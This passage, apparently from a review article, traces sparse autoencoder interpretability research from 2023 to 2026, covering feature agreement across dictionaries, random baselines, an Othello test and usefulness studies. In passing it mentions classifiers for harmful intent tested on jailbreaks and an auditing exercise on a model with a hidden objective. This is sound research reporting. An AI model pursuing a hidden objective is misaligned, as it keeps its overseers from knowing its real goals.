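In the announcement, the team said plainly that they had not found all the features. They also reported a better result, preliminary and unreleased, for layer 4 of GPT-2 small, where they had trained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. Perplexity rose by only 2.6, with about 60 features active per token.

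The team thought that people with more expertise might be able to close the remaining gap, or that some features might not be directions, in which case superposition would explain only part of what the model represents. They also warned that even a perfect reconstruction would not prove every feature monosemantic, and that further reductions in error might require ever more features.

On the same day, Riggs wrote in the companion post that the team was "quite close" to finding all the features of one layer in GPT-2. This optimism is hard to reconcile with that last warning. A feature that matters for one token in a million barely affects average perplexity, so many rare features could be missing even when the gap is small.

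### Anthropic's parallel result

Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper at a workshop in 2023, then published it at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, with Huben now listed first. By then, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had published similar results in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out on 4 October 2023, the same day as the third version of the Cunningham paper. *Towards Monosemanticity* cited that paper and, like it, built on the 2022 report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge.

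The Anthropic team succeeded on MLP activations. They trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and mainly analyzed one with 4,096. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that the features explained a substantial part of what the layer does. One feature was active on Arabic text. Switching it off made Arabic less likely to follow, and holding it on made the model write Arabic. They left open whether a model is really composed of such features or the features are only a convenient description.

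Huben compared the two projects in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) and regarded them as a form of replication. The main differences were these:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Residual stream | MLP activations |
| Language model | 6 or 24 layers | 1 layer |
| Parameters outside the word embeddings | 19 million or 300 million | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) |
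| Tokens used to train the SAE | About 10 million | 8 billion |
| Matrices for computing strengths and rebuilding | The same | Separate |
| Dead features | Left alone | Restarted during training |

Any of these differences could help explain why Anthropic succeeded on the MLP. Bricken and colleagues stressed that more training data made the features seem sharper, and that restarting dead features let a dictionary of a given size represent more. The simpler model may have helped too. In a one-layer transformer, no later layers can transform what the MLP adds to the residual stream, so a feature's effect on the output is easier to follow than in layer 2 of Pythia-70M.

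*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a similar result for another one-layer model. A significant fraction of the MLP features were interpretable, and most were spread over many neurons. Because both models had only one layer, neither result showed whether an SAE could learn thousands of good features from the MLP layer that Riggs had studied.

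## What do later negative results say about features of this kind?

Riggs had two reasons to trust the 600 features. A second dictionary had also learned them, and the ones Riggs inspected made sense to a human reader. Later studies have tested both reasons, and others have tested whether SAE features are good enough to use. Most of these studies examined SAEs with tens of thousands of features and newer ways of enforcing sparsity, so their results apply to the 2023 dictionaries only by inference. Huben ran the closest test of the 2023 method, training an SAE of nearly the same design on a model that plays a board game.

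### How much do dictionaries agree?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart in the other SAE, both in the weights that compute the feature's strength and in those that rebuild the activations. Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was almost the same when they used MCS to find the counterparts. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features appeared in just one.

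These were TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty and instead keep the k strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and found that SAEs with the 2023 penalty agree with each other more than TopK SAEs do. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a match of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

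| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 design | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| 2023 design | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The low agreement between modern SAEs therefore says little about the older design, which is more consistent but less accurate.

The 2023 dictionaries were also limited by their small training set of about 10 million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one newer design on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Some of the features that Riggs's filter rejected might therefore have had a match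 after more training. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

The features that pass such a filter do seem to be more important. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstruction, then removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more harm. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features were also more likely to concern fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for the stable features. Riggs's low-MCS feature for the letters "rom" fits this pattern.

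A low MCS doesn't show that a feature is unreal. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions to show how real features can fail to match. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and nearly every SAE found them. The other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs located the plane but divided it differently each time, so a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

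Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features collapsed. This matters for Riggs's argument because agreement that came only from patterns in the text should have survived. MCS therefore seems to depend on something the model learns in training, at least for TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

### Does a readable feature have to be a learned one?

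Readability does not separate trained models from random ones so well. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It then received passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

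The scores carried some information, since they fell almost to chance when the researchers gave the model fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual representation. But the structure the descriptions captured may have come from the text. Suppose the inputs are already sparse sums of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse sum with the same strengths and new directions. A layer of random weights can therefore pass on structure that was already in its input. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect explains their main result.

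The finding is less damaging to the July post than the title suggests. Heap and colleagues report that random versions of smaller models, including Pythia-70M, scored relatively low, and that the gap between random and trained models narrowed as models grew. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while features from trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers.

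By that standard, a feature for the letter "w" is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Feature 52 is better evidence, because it responded differently to the same dollar sign depending on the text before it. But random layers also mix in some context, so confirming this would require running Riggs's tests on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights.

### Can an SAE find the features that are there?

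Huben tested this in March 2024 with a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the board from such a model's activations. For each of the 64 squares, they can tell whether it is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece. This makes 192 possible features, and Huben's probes detected 180 of them with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.)

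Huben then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the model's residual stream, using the same design as the September paper. Only 9 of the 180 board features had a dictionary feature that reached the same threshold, and all nine merely separated empty squares from occupied ones. The number rose to 33 with two changes suggested by readers: using an earlier layer, and using separate matrices for computing feature strengths and rebuilding activations.

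The weakness of Huben's model probably didn't cause the negative result. The model made illegal predictions 5% of the time, against 0.01% for the original Othello model, but another group reported very similar results on the original. Too little data could still be the cause, since one reader thought the SAE needed 10 or 100 times more.

Another explanation came from a reader's conversation with Riggs. If long runs of same-coloured pieces are common, the SAE may achieve a lower loss by representing a whole run than by representing each square. Huben found a feature that was active when five neighbouring squares in a column were all white. This would be a real case of the "blue square" problem, in which the SAE combines features that the model represents separately.

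Huben also repeated the training with ten random seeds. The SAEs kept finding features for the same few parts of the board, so they largely missed the same features too, and comparing dictionaries cannot reveal a feature that all of them miss.

In a game, people can disagree about which features the model ought to have. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by generating artificial data from known features, as the 2022 report had done. Their task was much harder because the data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, compared with two per dimension in the 2022 data. About 20 features were active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, yet three of the four modern designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained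 about 71% of the variance.

An SAE can explain much of the variance with few correct features partly because some features are far more common than others. Under the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the SAEs recovered almost no others. But even when every feature was equally common, one SAE design explained about two-thirds of the variance while recovering 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, another design, recovered 99.9% of them.

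Such results depend heavily on the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another artificial test, in which TopK recovered 98% of the features when it kept 20 per data point but only 23% when it kept 50.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on artificial data, but not the one Riggs used, and Riggs expected only four to eight features per neuron. Their result therefore does not predict what share of Pythia-70M's features the July dictionary found. It does suggest that the 600 features were probably among the layer's more common ones, and that a low reconstruction error would not have meant that the dictionary was nearly complete.

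### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. In one baseline, they fixed the directions used to rebuild the model's activations at random values, and in another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions started at random and could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

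The baselines came close to the trained SAEs on several standard tests. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to detect a concept such as a text's language. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, where the goal might be to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

Most of these close matches come from the soft-frozen baseline, which is not very random. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with a target at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Huben had noted in the Othello work that a similarity of 0.6 can be enough for nearly perfect classification. The baselines with fully fixed parts did worse on most tests. They explained about 60% of the variance, against 85% for a trained SAE, and those with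 fixed directions scored at most 0.62 on editing. They still detected concepts well, perhaps because some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by luck.

Riggs's filter would probably have rejected the features of the soft-frozen SAEs. If two of these SAEs started from different random directions and both moved as far as they could towards the same target, their features would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below feature 52's 0.99. The baselines therefore weaken readability as evidence more than they weaken agreement between SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

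### Are the features useful?

Riggs hoped to pick out features such as honesty. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well SAE features capture a similar concept, harmful intent, meaning whether a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful.

The team trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 examples. It then tested them on requests from other datasets, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to trick a model into complying. A linear probe on the ordinary activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature did worse. Classifiers that used five or more SAE features did almost as well as the linear probe, but they lost more accuracy when the data changed. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to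 rely on accidental patterns.

In March 2025 the team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority because of the harmful-intent result, failures other groups had reported on related tasks, and a growing list of known flaws in SAEs. The team still thought SAEs were useful for some purposes and had used them to find a mistake in its own data. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks.

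Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after comparing SAE classifiers with ordinary ones on many datasets. The SAE classifiers rarely did better, and mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues found in their 2025 benchmark, AxBench, that even simple methods outperformed SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.

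Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a later comparison of two ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole difference.

All of these studies used much larger SAEs than Riggs's, on much larger models. A small 2023 dictionary would presumably do no better, though nobody would have looked for harmful intent in a 70-million-parameter model.

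### What do defenders of SAEs say?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that classification is a poor test because a linear probe is trained on labelled examples of the exact concept, so even a perfect SAE might not beat it. The DeepMind team partly agreed, saying it had become less sure that a perfect SAE should outperform a probe. But it still considered the size of the gap to be evidence against SAEs, since a good one should come close.

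Marks saw more promise in tasks for which no suitable labels exist. In one experiment, Marks and colleagues started with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. A person read the SAE features and switched off those related to gender, which removed the bias without any examples that separated gender from profession. This is close to what Riggs had in mind. The success became less impressive when a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later worked well on the same task.

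Similarly, in an exercise where teams audited a model for a hidden objective, SAEs were among the tools, but searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative.

Another defence, which Peng and colleagues made in 2025, is that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Training a probe requires already knowing what to look for. In an October 2026 review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a probe when the target is known. They find SAEs more compelling when a reusable set of features helps with discovery or with many different questions.

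Their survey also separates claims that the July post conflated. A feature may recur across dictionaries, have an accurate description, help with a task, or play a part in the model's own computation, and evidence for one of these is not enough to establish the others. They write that recurrence "alone does not validate" what a feature means.

Riggs's method of testing effects holds up better. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction mixes the effect of an edited feature with the damage from reconstruction errors. Riggs avoided this problem by subtracting only the feature's own contribution. But even an edit without this problem can mislead. The survey describes a case from 2024 in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using.

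### What did the original team go on to do?

The five collaborators later took different directions. In 2024, Cunningham helped Anthropic apply SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and Riggs was among the researchers who tested SAEs on models trained on board games. In chess, the SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues did not see this contrast in their scores for large language models.

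Sharkey became more critical of the idea that a dictionary lists a model's true features, and in 2025 argued with several co-authors that SAE features are not canonical, meaning that no one dictionary gives the correct set of basic units. A larger SAE often replaces one feature with several more specific ones, and a second SAE trained on the first one's features can split them further. If so, the number of features in a layer depends partly on the size of the dictionary, which undermines estimates such as Riggs's 8,000 to 16,000.

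Huben, who posts on LessWrong under the name Aizi, welcomed Anthropic's result as proof that the approach could find interpretable features in a production-scale model. In another experiment, Huben trained SAEs on points in a plane that formed visible clusters. Each feature was active for the points of one cluster, so the features behaved like a clustering algorithm. One of the DeepMind researchers has similarly described SAEs in language models as a way of grouping activations that can suggest hypotheses but is unlikely to reveal the directions the model uses.
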